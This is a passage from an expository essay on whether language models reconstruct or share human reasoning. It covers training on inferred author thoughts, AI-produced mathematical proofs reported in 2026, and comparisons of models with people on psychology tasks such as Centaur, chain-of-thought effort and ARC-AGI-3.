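One of their pages explains principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction in which data vary most. The page tells readers, in rather awkward English, to "decentralize" the data first, meaning to subtract the average. It says that the method won't work otherwise, but not why. The inferred thought explains that without this step, the method would respond to where the data lie as well as to how they vary.

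A small example confirms this. The points (10, −1), (10, 0) and (10, 1) vary only vertically. The page's method chooses the axis along which the sum of squared distances from the origin is largest. If the average isn't subtracted, this sum is 300 for the horizontal axis and 2 for the vertical one, so the method picks the horizontal axis, along which the points don't vary. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), changes the sums to 0 and 2, so the method picks the vertical axis.

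The thought inferred for the page's next step uses the covariance matrix, its eigenvectors and the Rayleigh quotient, a standard but more advanced way to solve the same problem. Anyone who knows these will find the passage easier to follow, but nothing in it suggests that its author was thinking of them.

### How much the thoughts helped

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. They trained it further on 8 billion tokens, using mathematical web pages in various forms. The scores are percentages on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students, and GSM8K, a benchmark of easier word problems.

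| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, without repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases of the smaller collection | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The smaller collection with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The paper's summary compares 25.4 with 5.7, which inflates the apparent gain because the 5.7 comes from training on the same pages about 16 times. The comparison with a model trained on 8 billion fresh tokens is more informative. The model trained on a small collection with inferred thoughts scored more than twice as high on MATH as this one, which was trained on nearly 17 times as much human writing without them.

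It is less clear that the thoughts helped because they explained the passages they belonged to. In one variation, Ruan and colleagues separated the thoughts from their passages and mixed them with unrelated text, and the model still scored 22.4 per cent on MATH. In another, they trained the model normally but had it reason in ordinary text during the test, without the markers for thoughts, and its score fell to 20.3 per cent.

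So most of the gain on MATH can come from training a model on a lot of explicit mathematical reasoning, whichever page it came from. Keeping each thought with its passage helped further only when the model could also use the thought format in the test. The difference was larger on GSM8K, where separating the thoughts from their passages reduced the score from 33.6 to 20.2. But removing the thought markers in the test reduced it almost as much, to 23.0, so this difference may also be largely due to the format.

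### A model that supplies its own thoughts

In the experiment above, a more capable model wrote all the thoughts. Ruan and colleagues also let TinyLlama write its own, after a start on 240 million tokens of text for which GPT-4o-mini had supplied them. The model proposes four thoughts for each passage, and the software gives each one a weight:

w = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

A thought gets a high weight if it is likely in itself and makes the passage easier to predict. Dividing by q(Z | X) keeps a thought from gaining an advantage merely because the model proposes it often.

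Suppose the model proposes two thoughts for the passage on subtracting the average. One is a platitude about preparing data, with p(Z) = 0.01, p(X | Z) = 0.001 and q(Z | X) = 0.02, so its weight is 0.0005. The other explains how an average far from zero distorts the method's results, with values of 0.004, 0.01 and 0.008, so its weight is 0.005. (Real probabilities for whole paragraphs are vastly smaller.) The software picks a thought at random in proportion to the weights, so it is ten times as likely to pick the explanation. It does this for the whole collection, trains a new model on the results, and uses that model to write the next round of thoughts.

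Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and the models did better than those trained on the raw text alone, even with the same total training. Choosing from eight proposals worked better than choosing from four. But on GSM8K, when the model was given only a few examples before the test, scores fell from round to round, while staying above those for raw text. Because the decline disappeared after training on similar problems, Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

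The model's own thoughts contain plain errors. One web page has a problem about the percentage decrease when someone cuts four feet from a 12-foot board. In its thought, the model subtracts 4 from 12, mistakes the remaining 8 feet for the decrease, and gets 66 per cent instead of 33. As with Gandhi and colleagues' wrong Countdown solutions, a model can apparently learn something from reasoning that reaches a wrong answer.

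### Whose thoughts are they?

Ruan and colleagues describe their procedure as decompressing the author's thought process. They also call GPT-4o-mini's thoughts a stand-in for the true human ones, and this second description is more accurate. They never compared an inferred thought with evidence of what an author was thinking. The weights aren't such evidence, because a thought gets a high weight for making the passage predictable, whether or not anyone had it.

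The method also expresses every inferred thought as text, so it could not return the confused mass and distant points that Hadamard pictured. It would produce a tidy paragraph about remainders, which might well be more useful to a learner. It produces reasons even where the author may have had none. The writer of the page on principal component analysis may have copied the instruction from a lecture without wondering why it was there.

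On another page, the writer asks why water always spirals down the drain in the same direction if random currents are responsible. Water doesn't always spiral the same way, and the Earth's rotation is much too weak to set the direction in a sink. GPT-4o-mini's thought repeats the false premise and supports it with a formula for the force that the rotation produces. The writer may have believed something similar, but probably without the formula, so a model trained on this thought would learn from a mistake that looks better founded than it was.

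To test whether a model can reconstruct the missing reasoning, researchers could record mathematicians thinking aloud as they work on a problem, then have them write up the solution. The model would infer their thoughts from the write-up alone, and judges would compare its inferences with the recordings. Solutions reached by an unusual route would be the most informative, because a model could guess a standard route from textbooks.

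Some of TinyLlama's gain must come from knowledge that GPT-4o-mini added. The larger model had learned from far more text, and it wrote more than two tokens of thought for every token of the original pages. The paraphrases with added reasoning also contained such knowledge, and they account for most of the difference between 11.2 and 25.4. The later rounds are better evidence that this knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain, because TinyLlama improved by training on thoughts it had written itself, though it had learned from GPT-4o-mini what such thoughts look like.

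Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, discuss a theoretical objection based on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. If a model learned only from a collection of text, the thoughts it writes about that text can't contain anything new about the authors.

The theorem is correct, but the thoughts can still help. The number 8,633 already contains all the information about its factors, yet reading that it equals 89 × 97 is a great help. A learner with limited time benefits when somebody else does the work. This suggests a modest reading of Ruan and colleagues' results, in which the inferred thoughts make explicit what follows from the text combined with what the model already knows, but don't recover anything about the author that left no trace.

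### From single words to whole programs

The idea is older than Ruan and colleagues' paper. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model to generate a short hidden thought at every token and rewarded the thoughts that made the following text easier to predict. The model wrote all its own thoughts, so the reasoning did not come from a stronger model. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent without any practice on such problems. The gain is small, but it shows that training on ordinary web text can reward a model for thinking before it predicts.

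Thinking-augmented pretraining, a method from 2025, is simpler. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how another model writes out its thinking about each document and developers add this to the training text. Passages with a lot of reasoning get longer commentary, so they take up a larger share of the training.

Zeng and colleagues themselves worked with software. A finished program contains little of the planning that went into it, so they had a language model simulate how programmers might have written the code for roughly 300,000 GitHub projects. A main agent describes the project's purpose and decides on an order for the files. For each file, another agent plans the contents, reads the files it depends on, and writes the code. To keep the simulation from drifting away from the real project, the researchers replaced the agents' code with the real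 code. They also revised the agents' thoughts step by step, keeping a revision only if it made the real code easier to predict.

They then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 model, on these simulated histories and another on the plain code. The score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, rose from 34.8 to 37.2 per cent, a difference of four problems out of 164. The MATH score rose from 2.2 to 3.8 per cent, but the GSM8K score fell by a point.

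The gain may be modest partly because the simulation leaves out debugging. Its agents write each file once, and the real code then replaces their version, so they never discover that a file they wrote is faulty and repair it, as programmers routinely do. Much of the real process of writing software also survives, because programmers save successive versions of their files, often with a note on what they changed. Comparing the simulated histories with the saved ones would show how accurate the reconstruction is.

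Kim and colleagues applied the method to general web text. They cut each document into pieces and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write a thought at every cut, leading from the text before it to the text after. With 32 thoughts per document, their small model predicted new web text as well as an ordinary model would after training on 1.8 times as much human writing. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much.

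This result matters because Kim and colleagues measured how well models predict human text, whereas Ruan and colleagues mainly measured test scores. If the thoughts resemble what lies behind the text, learning from them should help a model predict what people write. Kim and colleagues note that Ruan and colleagues found no such improvement on mathematical pages. Their own finding also has a less interesting explanation, which is that documents with added thoughts can be repeated more often before a model starts to memorize them. The advantage grew with the number of thoughts, but most of it came from this longer training.

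To find out how much their model had learned from the model that wrote the thoughts, they repeated the experiment with a model five times larger. The larger model gained more from the added text than the small one did, although a stronger model should have less to learn from the one that wrote the thoughts. This is a fair argument that such learning wasn't the only cause of the gains. But the larger model was still much smaller than the one that wrote the thoughts, so it could still have learned from it.

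### The claim that models can only rearrange

Riley also makes an argument that does not depend on the brain. Scientists sometimes replace a whole way of describing the world because they are dissatisfied with it. In his essay in The Verge, he says a model has no reason to be dissatisfied with its training data. It may recombine people's knowledge in interesting ways, but it stays within their vocabulary, as a "dead-metaphor machine".

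Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a more careful argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, March 2025). They compare language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, but nobody thinks the market is an intelligent person. They think we should understand language models the same way, as a new way to summarize and reorganize what people have recorded.

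This explains a lot about how models work, and it allows that they may produce something new. A market price is new information, since none of the traders knew it beforehand. But Gopnik has also argued that models mainly pass on what people already know, while children discover new things by trying them out in the world. Mathematics is hard to fit into that contrast, because a model can test a proof without a body or a laboratory by having a computer check whether each step follows.

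A mathematical result is also easy to compare with the record, at least in principle. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that he had marked them as open because he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in the published literature. This was useful work, and it is what one would expect of a cultural technology.

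Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own. Nobody found the result in earlier work, although people found similar results with similar proofs.

### The mathematics of 2026

By September 2026 the strongest models had almost exhausted benchmarks such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. OpenAI turned to problems whose answers nobody knew. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure, and each of these took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.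 IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

Some manuscripts were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. A company representative said about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

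For many of the others, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This tests the argument very strictly, but it doesn't show that the statement being proved is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to read the definitions. It also doesn't check any accompanying paper written in English.

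That last gap appeared in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI published the solution in September as a paper and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader who studied the paper to learn how the verified proof works would have studied the wrong argument.

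Outsiders have by now examined several results, in quite different ways:

- The October manuscripts include a partial step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis places all the function's important zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2, and the manuscript rules out any with a real part above 7/8. Human experts have worked through this proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.
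- Another manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. It has a Lean certificate, but when it came out hardly anyone understood the proof, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*.
- On 26 October OpenAI claimed half of another Millennium problem, a proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists whom the company had chosen checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem, and accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages, which OpenAI had not released and which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand".
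- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran it through several independent checkers. A day later they certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

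The prize for the Riemann Hypothesis will take longer. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that the Clay Institute requires journal publication followed by at least two years of scrutiny.

These results refute the claim that models can only rearrange the record, if that means they can't establish anything people didn't already know. The voting effect that lets a network outplay the chess players it learned from can't explain them, because nobody in the record had a proof to vote for. One result contradicts the prevailing opinion. OpenAI's model produced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption among computer scientists about the minimum time that algorithms need to solve certain problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the disproof has a Lean version, and that OpenAI has asked a group including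 two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to verify and explain the disproof.

Every proof, including Euclid's, can be described as a rearrangement of known definitions and axioms. The Riemann proof, for instance, depends directly only on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people built in Lean over years.

These results don't refute Riley's narrower point about new vocabulary, because they all answer questions that people had asked, in terms that people had defined. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof is an important milestone but unlikely to change how physicists work. Mathematicians can't tell whether a model will introduce a concept they want to adopt until they have read the proofs.

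### Did the models learn to think like mathematicians?

Some evidence suggests that the models relied heavily on human methods. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it, and he thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the model recovered a human method from a few difficult papers and sustained the long work needed to complete it. For the other half of the problem, the mass gap, Witten knows of no comparable starting point and expects a solution to be far off. A proof of the mass gap would be much better evidence that a model can develop its own methods.

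The model took Balaban's techniques from the record, but its use of them doesn't show how it chose among them or detected that an approach was failing. For that it may have relied on habits learned from human writing, and perhaps also on reinforcement learning, in which a program can reward correct proofs without any human example. The pretrained models that Yue and colleagues studied could already solve most of the problems that the versions trained further with reinforcement learning could, but those were models from early 2025, tested on problems with known solutions. OpenAI has not named its model or published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much each kind of training contributed.

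The models certainly work on a larger scale than humans do. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and check it, according to Mint. Alpöge says that his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, and that he released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A mathematician needs good judgement about what to try partly because she has so little time, but a system that can write so much and check the result can pursue ideas that she would reject on instinct.

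The style of the proofs is weaker evidence. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the manuscript "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that much of it was unclear and that it kept naming earlier work without discussing it. Human thinking can also produce mathematical writing that most readers can't follow, as it did in Thurston's terse papers on foliations, so the manuscript's style might not mean that the model's reasoning is alien to people.

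OpenAI did release shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. These could help, but a summary may differ from the actual reasoning as much as Haiku's account of carrying did. Complete transcripts, including abandoned attempts, would be more useful. Researchers could compare them with recordings of mathematicians working on the same problem and see whether the model and the mathematicians try the same special cases and give up at the same points.

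Researchers could test how much human writing contributed by training a model only on formal statements and a proof checker, with no mathematical prose. If it reached the same theorems through much the same intermediate results, the similarity would come from mathematics itself, as it may when two chess programs both learn to look ahead. If it failed, or used lemmas that no person would think of, the prose had probably taught the other models something about how people choose their steps.

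Mathematicians have to work out the reasoning that could have led to the machine's proofs, as Ruan and colleagues' model did for web pages. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on this. The mathematicians who worked through the partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis had some help because a person had already edited the manuscript to make it readable.

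## People and models on the same tasks: choices, effort and errors

Psychologists have given simple tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines or remembering a face, to many thousands of ordinary people. They logged every choice, and often the time it took. Researchers can give the same tasks to a language model and compare its behaviour with people's. A task like proving the Riemann Hypothesis would allow little comparison, because hardly anybody can attempt it.

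Matching answers are weak evidence of a shared process, partly because a person and a model may agree just by being right. Suppose each answers 95 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. They will agree on about 90 per cent of the questions if their mistakes are unrelated, and on all of them if their mistakes are identical, so only agreement above 90 per cent suggests a shared process. When both get every question right, response times and altered tasks can still reveal a difference, as with Anna and Ben.

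### Ten million choices written out as text

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session from 160 experiments as text, starting with the instructions and then recording which key the participant pressed on each trial and what happened. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The tasks range from gambling and memory tests to predicting the weather from tarot cards.

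The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had pretrained on ordinary text. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. The loss counted only the tokens for people's responses, so training rewarded Centaur for predicting choices and not for reproducing instructions.

They kept a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. For slot machines, a standard model keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays and corrects it after every reward r:

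V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each machine, and α is 0.5. A reward of 1 raises her estimate for the machine she chose to 0.75. A second formula turns the difference between the two estimates into a probability, perhaps 65 per cent, that she will choose the same machine again. This model may be wrong, but it contains an explicit procedure, which Centaur does not.

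Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Its average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for those models and 0.58 for Llama. It gave the response a person actually made a probability of roughly 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models and 56 per cent for Llama. The comparison is a little unfair to the psychologists' models, because Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameter values for all participants (*Centaur*, 2024 preprint), whereas psychologists usually fit such models to one person at a time.

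Centaur also did well on tasks missing from its training. Psych-101 contains a game in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur was still the best predictor when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It was also the best predictor when a third slot machine was added to a game with two. It beat Llama at predicting answers to logic questions from a law school admission test, although Psych-101 has no experiments on logical reasoning.

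The researchers also analysed response times, which are usually longer when several responses are about equally likely. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 0.69 for two options at 50 per cent each, but only 0.20 for a split of 95 to 5. Statistical models that used the entropy of Centaur's predictions accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75 per cent using Llama's predictions and 77 per cent using the cognitive models'. All three figures are so high because they also include variation explained by groupings in the data, such as differences between individuals.

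This is weaker evidence of a shared process than it looks. Centaur does the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, so the researchers measured its uncertainty, not its effort. Any system that can predict where people's choices are divided can also predict roughly where people hesitate.

### Centaur without a person to follow

In the main tests, Centaur predicted only a participant's next choice, given everything the participant had done so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why this can be too easy. Suppose a person plays one slot machine for 53 trials, notices that the other now pays better, and plays that one for the remaining 47. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is wrong only once after the first trial. But if the rule has to play the game itself, repeating its own last choice, it never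 switches machines.

Binz and colleagues anticipated this objection and let Centaur play three games making its own choices. In the horizon task, in which people learn about two slot machines and sometimes have several more turns to use what they learn, it scored 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8. It also explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In the spaceship game, some of its runs resembled people who plan ahead, some resembled people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and some were mixtures, much as in the human data.

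Namazova and colleagues got worse results. In their version of the horizon task, people explored more when they had six turns left than when they had one, but Centaur did not. Both results may be right, because the two teams measured different things and players can earn similar amounts while playing quite differently. In a second task, the better machine became the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama adapted more convincingly, although it predicted choices less accurately. The "participants" for this task were simulated with the learning formula, which is a weakness because the formula only approximates people.

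The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. Centaur kept using the old rule, or lost track of the right one, much more often than people did.

### Too much memory and too few instructions

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at Bristol, found that Centaur behaved in ways no person could. According to O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people commonly recall about seven. It could also give response times of one millisecond when prompted. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the model lacks the most basic limits on human thought.

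Psych-101 includes tests of memory for digits, so Centaur was trained on people's results. But every digit remains in its input, and training on lists of ordinary length did little to make it forget a list of 256 digits. This matters when comparing methods, because people's methods are partly ways of coping with their limits. For example, people break a telephone number into groups to remember it, which a system that can look back at the whole number doesn't need to do.

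Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the description of the task. On the four tasks where it had done best, they tried three changes: deleting the instructions, replacing them with an order always to answer J, and deleting everything except the list of choices. Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks after each of the first two changes, and on two tasks after the third.

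They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. The result for bare choices supports this conclusion and shows that a model can beat the cognitive models on some tasks without a description of the task. The order to answer J is a less convincing test. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will press, and the transcript shows this participant pressing other keys despite the order. A human observer would also soon decide that the participant was ignoring the order.

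Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the changed versions, so it does make some use of them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) distinguishes four things a model might use: the instructions, what the participant sees, the feedback and the earlier choices. The strongest form of the criticism is that the earlier choices alone are enough. Liu and Ding's own results contradict this for their four tasks. However, they tested only four of the 160 experiments, as did an earlier critique.

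Bowers and colleagues also object that prediction is not explanation. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step. Binz told O'Grady that researchers could use Centaur to test experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories. The paper gives an example.

In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts liked each. The experts' reliability ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. A version of DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more supporters and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the three rules in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. In all the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did, people had picked the product with fewer supporters because a better expert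 liked it.

So the researchers combined both considerations in a weighted average. Suppose the best and worst of four experts like product A, while all but the best like product B. By number of supporters, B wins 3 to 2. If each expert counts half as much as the next better one, A wins by 1.125 to 0.875. When the two scores are averaged, A wins if the second gets more than 80 per cent of the weight. The new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and psychologists can read and test it. Other procedures could still lead to the same choices, but the rule is more useful for understanding human thinking than Centaur's predictions alone.

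### The length of a chain of thought

Unlike Centaur, a reasoning model spends more effort on some problems than on others, because it writes a longer chain of thought for them. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the length of these chains with the time people took on seven kinds of reasoning problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. Within each kind, the model tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. It also wrote more on the kinds of problem that took people longer overall. The match is informative because developers train such models to reach correct answers, not to take as long as people do.

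A correlation between people's times and the length of a model's text does not show that they take the same steps. A bubble sort and a merge sort both take longer on a longer list, so their times would correlate strongly across lists of different lengths. But doubling a long list roughly quadruples the work for a bubble sort and only slightly more than doubles it for a merge sort. To compare procedures, researchers would need to vary one feature of a problem at a time and see whether people's times and the length of the model's text grow in the same way.

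Question length can also produce a correlation, since people take longer to read longer questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examines problems that require choosing the best explanation. People took much longer on longer items, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and time. Human times still correlated with the number of tokens the models wrote after the researchers controlled for length, so reading time doesn't explain all of the correlation. The remaining correlation was very clear for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

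Critics of de Varda and colleagues questioned whether the written reasoning is thinking or a performance. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) lists the exchange. Replying to one critic, de Varda and colleagues argued that a chain of thought need not be a faithful account of the model's reasoning to reflect how much effort a problem takes people. That defence is reasonable, because a measure can track effort without showing how it was spent. But in making it, they give up any claim that models and people reason in similar steps.

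*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* also reports that changing how much two GPT-OSS models were allowed to reason did not change how closely their effort followed people's. This suggests that the match comes mostly from the problems rather than the amount of reasoning. The number of tokens is only a rough measure of effort. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often checks its work several times after finding the right answer, so some of the length of its reasoning reflects this habit rather than the problem's difficulty.

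### When talking it through makes things worse

More thinking doesn't always help people. In a classic experiment, participants who described a face in words were then worse at recognizing it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which verbal thinking harms people's performance and gave them to models with and without a chain of thought. GPT-4o took part in all six:

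| Task | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% |
| Recognizing a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (one set of sentences) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% |
| Judging when water will reach the rim of a tilted cup | 38% correct | 40% |
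| Choosing the best flat (when one was clearly better) | 80% correct | 87% |

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and was asked whether a new string followed them too. People often learn to recognise such strings without being able to state the rules, and some studies find that trying to state them makes people do worse. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, got 57.7 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o got 94 per cent on the same problems by answering directly, though the two are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Most of the other models also did worse with a chain of thought, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

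All six models tested on the face task did worse with a chain of thought, although for one of them the difference could have been chance. The researchers had made the task hard to solve in words. Every face in a set fitted the same description, such as a young woman with long brown hair, so knowing the description didn't help to identify the right one. A person or a model relying on it would do badly, so the similarity between people and models here could come from the task alone.

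The third task is more informative. The models had to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle and so allowed a perfect score. When people try to explain the labels, they tend to look for a general rule and are slow to accept the exceptions. GPT-4o did the same. With a chain of thought, it still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 rounds, although its input contained all the correct answers. The task didn't require this mistake, and models could avoid it if the researchers told them to match licence plates. The models may have learned to prefer general rules from people's written explanations, in which case the record does contain this human habit. But the preference could also have come from other parts of their training.

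On the remaining tasks, models did not share the human weakness. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o became much better at noticing it, probably because its training data included a great deal of logic, though Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro became somewhat worse on the same sentences. In the flats task, people saw each of 48 facts for only a few seconds and couldn't keep them all in mind, while the models could reread theirs and add them up. In the cups task, people do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. The models had no experience of movement to draw on, and a chain of thought made no significant difference to their results.

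Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models can still do worse when they reason at length, though on different tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intentions but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about simple physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and found that longer reasoning hurt performance only on the most complex problems. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognizing palindromes when it used its thinking mode, while Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

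These results show that the harm persists, but not that it still follows the human pattern. A person checking whether a long word is a palindrome would surely do better by going through it letter by letter.

### Picturing an umbrella

Some tasks seem to need a picture in the mind. In one, people imagine a capital D, turn it a quarter turn to the left, and put a capital J underneath. Most people who manage this say they see an umbrella. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study mental imagery, assuming that words alone would not be enough to solve them.

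In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) wrote dozens of new items of this type, so that the items could not have been in the models' training data. They gave them as text to language models and to 100 people. The best models did significantly better than the average person. Reasoning models did best when they could write the most before answering.

The result weakens the assumption that the task requires imagery. A model could describe the turned D as a dome with a flat base and the J as a stem with a hook at the bottom, then name an object with both. That doesn't show that people work this way, since most of them report seeing the shape. But a study that McCarty and Morales cite found that people with aphantasia, who have no mental images, were slower but more accurate at mental rotation, apparently because they used other strategies. A similar comparison of times and errors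 could show whether models are more like people with aphantasia or people without it, which scores can't show because both strategies lead to the umbrella.

### Games without instructions

Most of these tasks come with instructions, so a model can draw on what people have written about similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives no instructions. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules in new ways.

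People can solve all of the games. *VISTA* (2026) describes the organizers' study of 486 members of the public, in which ten people who had never seen a game tried each one. Their results set the standard for the score on each level, which is

(human moves / model's moves)²

with a maximum of 115 per cent. If a good first-time player needs 10 moves and a model needs 100, the model scores 1 per cent. A model that finished every level with twice as many moves as the human standard would score only 25 per cent, so a low score can mean either failure or clumsy success.

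At the release in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of the leading models, 0.37 per cent. The April revision of the paper put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day in September because the foundation ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the first score as the one to compare with earlier models. The second shows that Astra can play in about as few moves as the human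 standard with the right help keeping track of what it has tried.

Much of people's early advantage may have come from their eyesight. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the grids in five of the games with short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment covered only five games, and the text versions could not reproduce all of the spatial logic, but the result suggests that the March scores do not measure only how well models explore.

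High scores since then don't show that models explore as people do, because the score counts moves, not the reasons for them. In *Schema* (2026), for example, an agent works out a program for an unfamiliar environment, whereas a person playing a new phone game presses a few buttons and forms a hunch. Both methods save moves. The recorded moves could show more than the totals, such as whether people and models try the same things first and are misled by the same coincidences.

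### Likenesses that the tasks can't explain

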